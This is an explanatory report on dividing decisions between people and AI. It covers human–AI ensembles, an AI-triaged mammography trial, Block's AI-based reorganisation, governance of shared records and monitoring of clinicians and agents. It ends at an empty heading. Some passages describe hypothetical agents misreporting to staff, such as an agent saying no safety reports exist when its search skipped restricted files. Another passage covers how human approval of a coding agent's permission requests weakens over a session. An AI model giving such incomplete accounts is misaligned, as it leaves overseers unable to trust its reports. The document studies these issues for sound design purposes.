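The most thorough summary of older experiments is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, meaning a study that pools the results of many others. Vaccaro and colleagues started from 5,126 papers and kept 74, with 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to report how well people performed alone, AI performed alone and the two performed together. They expressed the resulting 370 comparisons as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of their typical spread. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

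On average, people working with AI performed better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). An organization that cared only about the measured performance would, on average, have done better to use only people or only AI, whichever performed better.

Results varied widely around the average. The combination beat both people and AI alone when people were better than AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than AI alone when AI was better (g = −0.54). Combinations lost accuracy in tasks where people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27). In tasks where they created something, such as text or an image, the average was positive (g = 0.19), but there were only 34 such comparisons and the gain could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

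One set of experiments illustrates why relative strength matters. It used the same kind of interface for different tasks, and the AI was right 73% of the time in both of these:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it can't. An earlier study, *Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration* (Fügener and colleagues, 2019), fits this explanation. Its participants delegated cases to AI badly because they couldn't judge their own abilities, even though they were willing to use it and tried to follow the strategy the researchers gave them.

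These averages are outdated because the experiments used AI from mid-2023 or earlier, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks. If the pattern still holds, giving a person the final decision should now reduce accuracy more often than it did then. The experiments also tested a narrow range of designs. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, and only three experiments assigned different parts of a task to people and AI in advance. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence against adding a human approver by default, but it provides little evidence about other arrangements.

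Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2026) divide the decision differently in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*. They built a system in which an AI agent reduces the set of possible actions and a person chooses from what remains. The system controls how much people can choose, so they don't have to work out when to trust the AI. The researchers conclude that people and AI can do better together this way than either could alone, even in tasks that need a series of decisions. At the refund desk, the agent would remove options such as sending a replacement that is out of stock, but would not recommend one of the rest.

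### When human–AI ensembles gain

An ensemble combines several judgments of the same question. Choudhary, Marchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Ensembles*, argue that people and AI can gain from this even if neither is very accurate, as long as they make different errors. The reason is a mathematical identity for averaged estimates:

error of the average = average individual error − diversity

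Errors here are squared distances from the truth, and diversity is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own mean.

Suppose a repair part will take 10 days to arrive. The AI estimates 7 days and a planner estimates 12. Their squared errors are 9 and 4, which average 6.5. The mean estimate is 9.5 and each estimate is 2.5 days from it, so their diversity is 2.5 squared, or 6.25. The squared error of the mean is 6.5 − 6.25 = 0.25, much lower than that of either estimate. Now suppose the planner sees the AI's answer first and says 8. She is still off by two days, so the average squared error is still 6.5, but her estimate is now too low, like the AI's, and no longer offsets its error. The diversity falls to 0.25, and the squared error of the mean rises to 6.25.

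The identity guarantees only that the average beats the typical member, not the best one. If the AI had estimated exactly 10 days, averaging its answer with anyone else's would have made the estimate worse. Diversity doesn't help by itself, because a wild guess adds error as well as diversity.

Choudhary and colleagues set two conditions for a useful human–AI ensemble. The AI must have enough data to do better than chance, and people must be able to do better than chance using information the AI lacks. Hiring can meet both conditions, because AI can compare résumés while interviewers notice how a candidate talks. A new product may fail the first condition because it has no past sales for the AI to learn from. Automated pricing may fail the second because people know nothing beyond what is in the data. The theory excludes generative AI, and the second condition gets harder to meet as AI analyzes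 interviews and photographs too.

One recommendation is for people and AI to make their judgments without seeing each other's, and for a third party, such as a manager, to combine them by a fixed rule. The organization can then compare the person's, the AI's and the combined judgment on every case, and stop combining them if it no longer helps. People also keep making their own judgments, which should protect their skill.

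The theory implies that if the shop replaces one of its two clerks with AI, it may do better to keep the less accurate clerk when that clerk's errors differ from the AI's. Adding AI and keeping both clerks makes most sense when the clerks often disagree with each other.

The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups of several people and several AI models were more accurate than people or AI alone, because people and AI made systematically different errors. Both worked from the same written information, which suggests that people can add something even when they know nothing the AI lacks. But there was no patient to examine or question, so the results may be different in a clinic.

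### MASAI: letting AI decide how many people look

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested a redesigned routine for breast cancer screening. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast), but breast radiologists are in short supply. In the trial, AI gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, so the AI never cleared a woman by itself.

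The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in equal numbers to this routine or to standard double reading (HealthDay, *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate*, 2026). The table gives the main results.

| Result | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
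| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | about 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With the new routine, radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% and the number of cancers found rose by 29%. Readings per examination fell from two to about 1.1, so roughly one examination in eight must have had a second reader.

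Detecting those extra cancers would be of doubtful benefit if they would never have caused trouble, so interval cancers are a better test. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) defines these as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 12% fewer with AI, and Lund University also reports 16% fewer invasive interval cancers and 27% fewer of aggressive subtypes.

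*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, points out that the 12% reduction was not statistically significant. The trial tested whether the new routine was worse by more than a set margin, and it wasn't. The rise in sensitivity was significant, but it came mostly from the extra cancers found at screening. The safest conclusion is that the new routine misses no more dangerous cancers than double reading and takes a little over half the work.

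MASAI differs from the four forms in that AI allocates people's attention, but people still make every decision. A refund desk could copy this by having one clerk read the claims that AI rates low-risk and two read the rest. To measure the bad claims its clerks missed as well as the hours saved, the desk would also need an equivalent of MASAI's interval cancers, such as a regular audit of paid claims.

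The routine still depends on the AI and the radiologists making different errors, but they sometimes make the same ones. *Performance across different versions* compared two versions of a screening AI on past examinations. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, but to only 44.5% of the interval cancers. If the AI's errors were independent of the radiologists', these shares would be about the same. Some interval cancers probably weren't visible yet, but others may be hard for both the AI and radiologists to detect. Under the MASAI rule, more than half of the interval cancers would have had only one reader.

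Another design keeps the radiologists' judgments separate from the AI's. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result, and AI acted as a third reader. An examination with a high enough AI score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This worked better than conventional double reading, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. It is an "either may flag" rule in which a flag leads to another look instead of a final decision, so a wrong flag does less harm. But the design keeps both human readers and adds discussions, so it doesn't save staff time.

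An organization also can't assume that a score means the same thing everywhere. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's AI on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with AI cut reading time by 32% and found 17.7% more cancers. When the researchers ran the system at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, the new cases differed enough from the old ones that the threshold needed resetting. A shop that tuned its risk scores on new coffee machines should likewise expect to reset its threshold when it starts selling secondhand ones.

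## Building and governing the shared context

However the shop divides a decision between the clerk and the agent, each can judge only what they see. A refund claim for a leaking coffee machine looks ordinary to a clerk unless she knows about thirty others like it, which would suggest a faulty batch. When AI maintains the shared context, it largely determines whether she learns about the other claims.

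### Building the record step by step

The AI begins by collecting records such as orders, emails, chat messages, payment logs, photographs and policies. It can collect only what people and machines have recorded. If a customer explains on the phone that her machine leaks from the bottom, and the clerk notes only "customer called", the records the AI collects from that call will not include the leak.

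Next, the AI links the records. The order number connects the customer to a machine, the serial number connects the machine to a batch, and the batch connects to a supplier, a warehouse shelf and the employee who decides whether to keep selling that batch. The AI also links work to constraints, so anyone who opens the claim sees the $200 limit and the date the supplier's warranty ends. Wrong links are hard to notice because each record looks correct by itself. If the AI merges two customers called Maria Lopez, it looks as if one customer claimed the same refund twice.

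Every entry also needs a source and a date. "The seal is defective" could be a laboratory result, a clerk's guess or the AI's own inference from photographs, and the entry should show which. Otherwise the AI may store its guess, read it back a month later and treat it as independent support for the same guess. The date when someone last confirmed an entry is more useful than the date it was written. A stock count can be out of date within an hour, while a warranty term may hold for a year, so each type of entry needs its own time limit.

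Access limits should apply before the AI agent searches the records. If the agent reads everything and then writes a summary for the clerk, it may reveal a supplier dispute from a file she had no permission to open. But hiding restricted files without a trace can mislead her. If the legal department restricts a file on burns from leaking machines, an agent without access finds no safety reports and may tell the clerk that there are none. It would be safer for the agent to report that its search did not cover every file.

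In the last step, the system ranks entries by how relevant they seem to the task and passes on a few of them, often as a summary. It has to select because an AI model can process only a limited amount of text at a time, and a busy supervisor will read far less.

### How a summary can settle a decision

Suppose the shop has sold 2,000 machines of one model and 40 have leaked. That is 2%, which is normal for coffee machines. But 30 of the 40 came from one batch of 250, where the leak rate is 12%. Across the other batches, it is about 0.6%.

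The agent could send the supervisor either of two accurate summaries. In the first, it reports that the model leaks at the normal rate and that the photographs support the claim, and asks whether to pay $340. In the second, it reports that 12% of one batch has leaked and that 90 machines from that batch are still in the warehouse, and asks whether to stop selling them. If she gets the first summary, she pays the refund and the shop sells the 90 machines without her ever considering whether to stop.

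In this case, the important choice was to group leaks by model rather than by batch. A software developer with no authority over product safety may have made that choice months earlier as a default setting.

The shop can reduce this risk by including in the summary how the records were grouped, how many were left out and what a different grouping would show. It can also test for the risk by giving two supervisors different but accurate summaries of the same finished case and comparing their decisions. If the decisions often differ, the shop should treat the rules for selecting and grouping records as part of the decision and make someone responsible for them.

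### Block's company world model

Block, which owns the payment app Cash App and the merchant service Square, has made a bold public case for shared context. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, and Roelof Botha, a Block board member and a partner at the investment firm Sequoia, published the essay *From Hierarchy to Intelligence* on March 31, 2026, about a month after Block announced more than 4,000 job cuts. They argue that hierarchies exist mainly to move information. A Roman officer could manage only a handful of soldiers, so the army added layers of officers who passed reports up and orders down. Companies still work this way, they write, and each extra layer slows them down.

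They propose that AI should carry this information instead. Block's employees work remotely, so there are already records of their decisions, plans, code and problems. AI uses these records to maintain a "company world model" that shows what people are building, what is blocked and where resources are going. A second "customer world model" uses transaction data to describe individual customers and merchants. Block sees both sides of many payments, the buyer's through Cash App and the seller's through Square.

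An "intelligence layer" uses the customer model to assemble offers from basic services such as lending and payments. In Dorsey and Botha's example, it detects that a restaurant's cash is running short before a slow season, puts together a short-term loan, adjusts the repayment schedule and offers this to the owner before she looks for financing. No product manager has decided to build that product. When the system can't assemble an offer because a service is missing, that service goes on the list of things to build.

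Three roles replace permanent middle management:

| Role | What the person does | What the role takes over from managers |
|---|---|---|
| Individual contributor | Builds and runs one part of the system | Decides about that part, using context from the world model |
| Directly responsible individual | Owns a problem across teams, such as merchants leaving, perhaps for 90 days | Sets priorities and can draw on several teams |
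| Player-coach | Builds things and helps colleagues develop | Looks after people and the quality of their work |

People also continue to handle ethical decisions, unfamiliar situations and cases where a mistake could threaten the company. Dorsey and Botha do not specify who decides whether a case belongs in one of these groups, who may correct the world model, or who chooses when two responsible individuals want the same lending engineers. They say the transition is at an early stage and expect parts of it to break.

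Block had 13,000 employees in late 2023, when Dorsey wrote that the company had grown much faster than its business. It cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and 931 in March 2025, according to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*. In early February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that up to 10% of the staff could lose their jobs during annual performance reviews. On February 26, Dorsey announced that Block would shrink from more than 10,000 people to fewer than 6,000. *Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha think AI can make middle management obsolete* (Munis, 2026) reports that he credited AI tools and smaller, flatter teams, and wrote that Block was not in trouble. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) noted that Block had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged. Earlier overhiring and pressure from investors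 could therefore explain much of the cut. The shares rose more than 20% before the market opened the next day, according to *Jack Dorsey lays off 40% of Block* (Kurtenbach, 2026).

In April, Dorsey told Fortune (2026) that Block had kept some extra staff in case it made mistakes in deciding whom to cut, and that it had made some mistakes. *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* (Adams, 2026) reports that by August he was saying Block developed and shipped products faster than before. This is the company's own claim, and Block has a growing commercial interest in it. In July, Block released Buzz, a workspace that AI agents join as members and that logs every action under the agent's own identity, according to PYMNTS's *Dorsey’s Block Turns AI Agents Into Real Employees* (2026). In November, it launched Builderlab, a platform based on Buzz that it offers to other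 companies.

Block's results for the third quarter of 2026 were strong, but they are weak evidence for the design. Gross profit rose 22% from a year earlier to $3.24 billion, compared with 24% growth in the last quarter of 2025, before the big job cut and the essay. Adjusted operating income rose 92% to $923 million. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes that rise almost entirely to Cash App's lending business, where new consumer loans grew 40% to $19 billion. This probably understates the effect of the job cuts, which Block expects to save $800 million to $900 million a year. That is up to $225 million a quarter, which would be about half of the $442 million increase in adjusted operating income. But cutting a job saves a salary whether or not a world model replaces what that person did. 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026) also reports an 11% fall in product development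 spending, but lower spending doesn't show that the remaining staff get more done.

Lending also brings costs. Block's losses on transactions, loans and consumer receivables rose 65.6% to $601.7 million, according to 品傳媒's *Block第三季比特幣毛利年減5成 Cash App降費拖累、全年財測上調* (2026). The customer world model might help Block choose borrowers, but that would not show that the company world model can replace managers.

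On November 4, the day after these results, Block told more employees it was eliminating their jobs, this time in customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content operations. In February, Dorsey had favored one large cut, arguing that repeated rounds damage morale and trust. The notice mentioned better tools for routine tasks and new reporting lines, but not AI specifically, according to Baller Alert's account of a Business Insider report. The official reason for the February cuts has stayed the same. On December 5, Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026) again relayed Dorsey's explanation that the chain of command slowed down information. Better evidence would come from comparing how long decisions took, and how often they were reversed, in teams that switched to the new structure at different times.

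### Who holds power once everyone can see

cutlefish, in *TBM 414*, a newsletter post about the essay, objects that Dorsey and Botha confuse legibility with legitimacy. A company is legible when someone can see and interpret what happens in it. Control over the company is legitimate when the people under it accept it as justified. Making work legible means filtering and simplifying it, and this gives power to whoever owns the model and chooses the filter. In cutlefish's view, Dorsey and Botha present this as freedom for employees without discussing who gains control or why anyone should accept it. They promise faster decisions and clearer information but don't say whom these should serve.

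The objection also applies to ordinary hierarchies, where managers filter what they pass on and employees rarely choose their managers. But an employee who thinks her manager has misrepresented her project usually knows whom to argue with. If the world model lists the project as low priority, she may not know whether that ranking came from a colleague, a developer's default or the AI. Giving every entry a source and a named person who can change it would partly answer the objection. It would not settle why the model's owners should have the final say, which depends on contracts, law and what employees are willing to accept.

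### An experiment with a grounded assistant

Dorsey and Botha expect shared context to reduce the need for people to pass on information. The best available experiment suggests it can also lead colleagues to turn to each other more. In *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks*, Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram, Biemann and Puranam describe a randomized trial with 316 employees in 42 teams at a European technology services firm. Some teams received an AI assistant customized with the firm's knowledge, while the rest worked as usual.

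The researchers looked at who worked with whom (the collaboration network) and who got knowledge from whom (the knowledge network). A person is central in a network if many connections lead to her or if she connects others. After three months, employees with the assistant were significantly more central in both networks than the control group. They had more connections and exchanged knowledge more often.

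Results differed by role. An earlier version of the paper, *The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks*, identifies the specialists as technical support staff and the generalists as sales staff. Specialists gained more centrality in the knowledge network, so colleagues seem to have relied on them more as sources. Generalists gained the most in productivity, measured as the number of projects they carried out.

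Random assignment makes it likely that the assistant caused these changes, but how it did so is less certain. The earlier version proposes that the assistant makes collaboration easier by acting as a translator, while the revision proposes that it frees up time to collaborate. Both versions also propose that it makes individuals more valuable as sources of knowledge. The control group had no assistant, so the trial cannot separate the effect of company knowledge from the effect of having any assistant. The number of projects doesn't measure their quality.

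The trial added an assistant to existing teams and did not test removing managers. An organization that builds a shared context should still expect its specialists to get more questions, at least in the first months, and should give them time to answer.

### What written procedures leave out

Amrita Ahuja, Block's finance and operations chief, said in October that AI agents "need more context" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending*). Collecting more documents provides only part of that context. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, argue that an AI system receives the procedure, while the organization runs on the procedure plus its exceptions, judgments and repair history, meaning what people learned and changed after things went wrong. They call the missing part decision-boundary knowledge.

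A procedure usually describes what to do under the conditions its author had in mind and rarely includes incidents where the same action failed. Staff pass these on as stories. The copier technicians in Julian Orr's ethnography, for example, exchanged accounts of difficult repairs that the official manuals left out. When an organization does write down a failure, it often records only a ban on repeating the action, so the next employee knows what to avoid but not how to recognize the situation.

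Li and Zhao propose a five-part record for each rule. Its parts are OPEN (a judgment that could fail, in a specific setting), IS (when it holds), BUT (a real case where it failed), ACTION and RESULT. Their example is a rule for customers who dispute a price or refund:

- OPEN: The agent should acknowledge the customer's feelings before discussing a solution.
- IS: This often helps when she is upset and has not yet said what she wants.
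- BUT: One customer kept asking for the refund amount. The agent kept expressing sympathy, and she became angrier.
- ACTION: If a customer wants a number, the agent goes straight to the amount, the conditions and the timing.
- RESULT: If this settles the matter, it supports the rule. If she rejects the amount because similar customers got more, the record may need another variable, such as fairness.

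The BUT has to add information beyond the opposite of the IS. "It doesn't help when she isn't upset" adds none, while the real incident shows that another variable matters, the kind of response the customer needs. Ideally, the two cases differ in only one variable that affects the decision. If several differ, someone has to split the incident into separate comparisons.

Once the organization knows the variable, it can ask about it in the next case, such as whether a customer wants someone to hear her out or wants a number. Li and Zhao call the unanswered question a suspension. Without that question, an agent may know only that the normal rule does not apply, and not whether to take a different action or first find out a missing fact. If the agent can't answer the question reliably, it can pass that specific question to a person.

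Li and Zhao give a limit on how much an organization can infer from a lack of new exceptions when deciding whether to stop collecting them. If T cases in a row reveal no new variable, then with confidence 1 − δ the chance that the next case reveals one is at most 1 − δ^(1/T). After 100 refund claims with no new variable, the 95% upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3%. At that rate, a desk with 1,000 requests a week would see about 30 cases a week that reveal a new variable. The calculation assumes that cases are independent, their mix stays the same and people report failures.

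Li and Zhao have not yet tested whether such records improve decisions. They say the method would look weaker if independent analysts could not agree on the variables, or if a fixed checklist worked just as well. They also warn against letting AI write the positive rules, because it can invent a plausible rule that nobody in the organization follows. It is safer to have AI suggest counterexamples and questions that people can check against real cases.

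### Why people keep failures to themselves

Telling colleagues a story is different from having it kept as a dated record with a name attached. A clerk who admits that she paid a fraudulent claim because the photographs looked convincing gives the agent useful information, but she may also give her manager a reason to rate her lower. Li and Zhao draw on research showing that employees keep quiet about problems when speaking up seems risky or pointless. People also fix problems locally and move on, so the organization never learns the cause.

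Job security is probably another reason. When a company has just cut jobs and attributed the cuts to AI, explaining their best judgments to an AI system can feel to employees like training a replacement.

When staff stop reporting exceptions, managers can wrongly conclude that the rules now cover everything. Li and Zhao call this silence-induced false stability. To detect it, the shop can compare reported exceptions with evidence that does not depend on staff reports, such as customer complaints or reversed refunds. If reported exceptions fall to zero while complaints stay level, staff have probably stopped reporting them.

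### Who may write, correct, hide and delete

An organization should decide who holds which rights over the shared context as carefully as it decides who can release a payment. The defaults below would suit the refund desk, though a hospital or a bank would need stricter ones.

| Right | Reasonable default | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Write | Clerks and agents may both add entries; the AI marks its inferences as such | A guess becomes a fact |
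| Correct | The owner of the source decides; anyone affected may object; the old version stays visible | Errors persist, or people quietly rewrite history |
| Hide | A person outside the team that the entry concerns decides, for a stated reason and period | Managers hide complaints about their own decisions |
| Delete | A records officer decides, following legal rules, and also removes summaries based on the entry | A deleted fact survives in a summary |
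| Select | The owner of the decision approves how the AI groups and ranks entries | A default setting decides |

When two entries conflict, such as the agent's refund claim and the clerk's safety report, the AI should show both until the owner decides. In the meantime, the shop has to act on one of them, and for a possible burn risk it should act on the clerk's report.

Block's Builderlab presents agents as named, auditable teammates (Faye, 2026, *Block Builderlab Launch Event 2026*). Naming agents in the record of their actions is useful because it lets people trace a bad entry to the agent that wrote it. For people, the same traceability can discourage candor. Li and Zhao suggest deciding separately who may read the raw account of a failure and who may read only the general lesson. They also raise the question of whether to keep learning records apart from performance and disciplinary records.

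The shop could let one trusted colleague collect the stories and publish only the variable and the question it raises. In a team of three clerks, everyone may still guess whose story it was. And if the shop suspects theft, it will want the name. It should decide when it would reveal a name before it asks for stories, because breaking a promise of confidentiality once would probably end the reporting.

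### Signs that the shared context is failing

Stale entries are the easiest sign to measure. Each month, the shop can pick 50 entries at random, ask their owners to confirm them and count how many are wrong. It should weight the sample toward entries that agents use often, since an outdated delivery time in an unused file harms nobody. A record that goes months without corrections is also suspicious, because people may have stopped reading it or given up on changing it.

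When clerks keep their own spreadsheet of bad batches, or phone each other about cases they used to discuss in writing, they no longer rely on the official record. The shop should ask them why before it forbids either practice. The official record may be slow or wrong, or the clerks may fear that managers use it to watch them. The spreadsheet may also be the only accurate list of bad batches, and a ban would remove it.

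The third sign is that staff justify a decision by citing the system instead of giving a reason. A customer who hears "The system flagged it" doesn't learn why the shop refused her refund, and the next clerk can't check the decision. A usable note gives the fact and the rule, for example that the serial number belongs to a machine the shop had already refunded. The shop can review 20 decision notes a month and ask the writers what fact would have changed the outcome. Writers who can't name one probably just followed the summary.

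## Monitoring the work and intervening in time

Even with an accurate shared context, a clerk can enter a refund as store credit by mistake, and an agent can keep paying small refunds on a faulty batch. Execution monitoring should catch such problems while someone can still act on them. The shop has to choose what to compare with what, how often to check, and when and how strongly to interrupt people.

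### What to compare, and how often

The simplest check compares an action with the decision behind it. Software that compares the clerk's entry with the supervisor's approval could catch the store-credit mistake before anything goes out. It can also compare the instruction with the result, for example by checking that the bank accepted the payment.

These checks miss cases where everyone carries out a bad decision correctly, such as the small refunds that each stay under the agent's limit. To notice the faulty batch, the shop has to compare results with what it expected. If 2% of coffee machines normally leak, a batch of 250 should produce about 5 leaks. Only about 1 in 200 normal batches would reach 12 by chance, so an alert at the twelfth leak would raise few false alarms.

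How often to check depends on how much can go wrong between checks. An agent that pays 20 refunds an hour at $150 each can spend $72,000 between daily checks but only $3,000 between hourly ones. Some checks should follow an event instead of a schedule. For example, a refund is ready to check once the clerk has finished the form, and an earlier check would mostly flag details she hasn't entered yet.

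When a check finds something, the system can respond in four ways:

| Response | At the refund desk | When it fits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | A note beside the claim mentions similar leaks | Minor or uncertain problems | People stop reading the notes |
| Ask for a reason | The clerk explains why she is paying twice for one serial number | The person may know something the system doesn't | Clerks paste in the same reason every time |
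| Pause | The payment waits until someone looks at it | Serious harm that is hard to undo | The customer waits, and nobody restarts the payment |
| Correct | Software cancels an identical second payment | Clear errors with a reversible fix | Nobody notices a wrong correction |

In a hospital, pausing could delay a treatment the patient needs, even when it looks like the safe choice. Any pause also needs a rule for who gets the case if the clerk can't settle it herself.

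### AI Consult in Nairobi's clinics

The most detailed evidence on this kind of monitoring comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes Penda's AI Consult, a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that checks clinicians' work during a visit.

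In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to get feedback, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. The second version runs in the background. Whenever a clinician leaves a key field, such as the notes, diagnosis or medications, the model reviews what she has entered so far. Its instructions include a summary of clinical guidelines and information about Penda's clinics. A green checkmark means it found no problem, and a yellow bell marks a moderate concern that she may ignore. A red alert opens a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing, but she can still keep her decision.

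Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. It first ran the check when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then she had often explained the plan to the patient, and changing it was awkward. Clinicians also waited in case an alert was still coming, until Penda added the green checkmark. Penda also had to relax the threshold for red alerts because early versions raised too many over missing details in patients' histories.

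WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes how a clinical officer named Njeri listened to an infant's chest and heard a whoosh, a possible sign of a heart defect. She says that without the tool, AI Consult, she would have missed it and sent the child home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics from January 30 to April 18, 2025. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians at each clinic access to AI Consult. For the others, it ran in "shadow mode", logging alerts without showing them. A panel of 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. From March on, clinicians with AI Consult made 32% fewer errors in taking histories, 10% fewer in choosing tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. The drop in treatment errors is about one fewer for every 14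 visits.

Patients in the AI group did not clearly do better. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of them said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered. The doctors who rated errors saw only the written record, and AI Consult led clinicians to write longer notes, so part of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

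### Alerts alone changed little

At first, clinicians often left red alerts unresolved. In both groups, 35% to 40% of visits ended "left in red", meaning the last check in at least one category was still red. Penda made the software faster and started what Korom and colleagues call active deployment. Skilled users coached their colleagues, and clinical leaders discussed real cases where an alert had improved care. Penda also told each clinician their left-in-red rate and how it compared with their peers'.

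By the end, the rate had fallen to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult but was still 40% among those without it. The tool reduced treatment errors by only 4% in the first month, which could be chance, and by 13% afterwards. Korom and colleagues take this as evidence for active deployment. But clinicians were also getting used to the tool, and Penda made several changes around the same time, so the study can't show which of these mattered. Among the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved, the rate rose again near the end.

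Clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the first check was red in at least one category fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group and stayed at 45% to 50% in the other group. Clinicians in the AI group may have made fewer mistakes, or they may have learned to write notes that the model was less likely to flag.

Shadow mode let Penda count the alerts that clinicians would have received, and a refund desk could test its thresholds the same way before turning alerts on. The serious drawback is that staff can't see urgent warnings. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician in the group without access to AI Consult, which logged several red alerts that the clinician could not see. An organization should decide which alerts are serious enough to show anyway before it runs a monitor silently.

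### The later randomized trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a trial of the same tool from April to July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care or a missed diagnosis. This time, there were no extra incentives or enforcement to make clinicians use the tool.

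| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 39,849 visits, 15 clinics | 9,691 patients, 16 clinics |
| Encouragement to act on alerts | Coaching, recognition, comparison with peers | None added |
| Quality of decisions | 16% fewer diagnostic and 13% fewer treatment errors | Higher odds of an appropriate diagnosis (1.74 times) and treatment plan (1.71 times) |
| Patients, with AI and without | 3.8% and 4.3% not feeling better | 2.2% and 2.0% had treatment failure |
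| Median time with the clinician | 16.4 and 13.0 minutes | 11 minutes in both groups |

Neither difference in patients' health was statistically significant. In the trial, treatment failure was slightly more common with AI, but the mix of clinics differed between the two groups. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, but could easily have missed a smaller benefit. It also began four days after the first study ended, so some clinicians in the control group had probably used AI Consult before.

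Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 72% of cases. Getting clinicians to use good alerts would therefore probably have helped more than making the alerts slightly more accurate.

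Following every alert would be a mistake, though. The experts judged about 4% of the red-alert advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of 1,469 visits from 2024, when Penda was using the first version. Penda's own audit of 100 visits with that version had found none. The gap is too large to be chance, so the two teams probably applied different standards of harm. An organization that audits its own monitor should have someone outside the project rate some of the same cases.

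### Why people stop reading alerts

Alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore alerts after seeing too many that don't matter, is hard to avoid when real problems are rare. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 refunds have a serious problem, and the shop can choose between two settings for its monitor. The share of alerts that clerks act on is a guess.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Problems flagged, of 10 | 9 | 7 |
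| False alarms, of 990 good refunds | 50 | 5 |
| Share of alerts that are real problems | 15% | 58% |
| Share of alerts that clerks act on | 20% | 80% |
| Problems the clerks actually stop | about 2 | between 5 and 6 |

The sensitive setting detects more problems but prevents fewer, because clerks learn that most of its alerts are false.

Checking more often produces more false alarms. If the shop checks every refund five times, and each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, then 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%, of the good refunds will set off at least one. In practice the figure would be lower, because repeated checks of the same refund tend to make the same mistakes.

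Anthropic measured a similar effect with 1,053 paid testers of its programming agent, Claude Code. During each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than usual. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing such requests with an automated check. A refund desk could tell its clerks that it runs similar tests, then plant a few obviously bad claims.

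People can also read too much into the absence of an alert. At Penda, raters found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits that ended with a red result for the diagnosis, 35% of those with yellow and even 21% of those with green. For the choice of tests, error rates were near 30% for all three colors, so the color gave almost no information about quality. A label such as "check finished" would let clinicians stop waiting without suggesting that the model has approved their work.

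### The nurses behind Sepsis Watch

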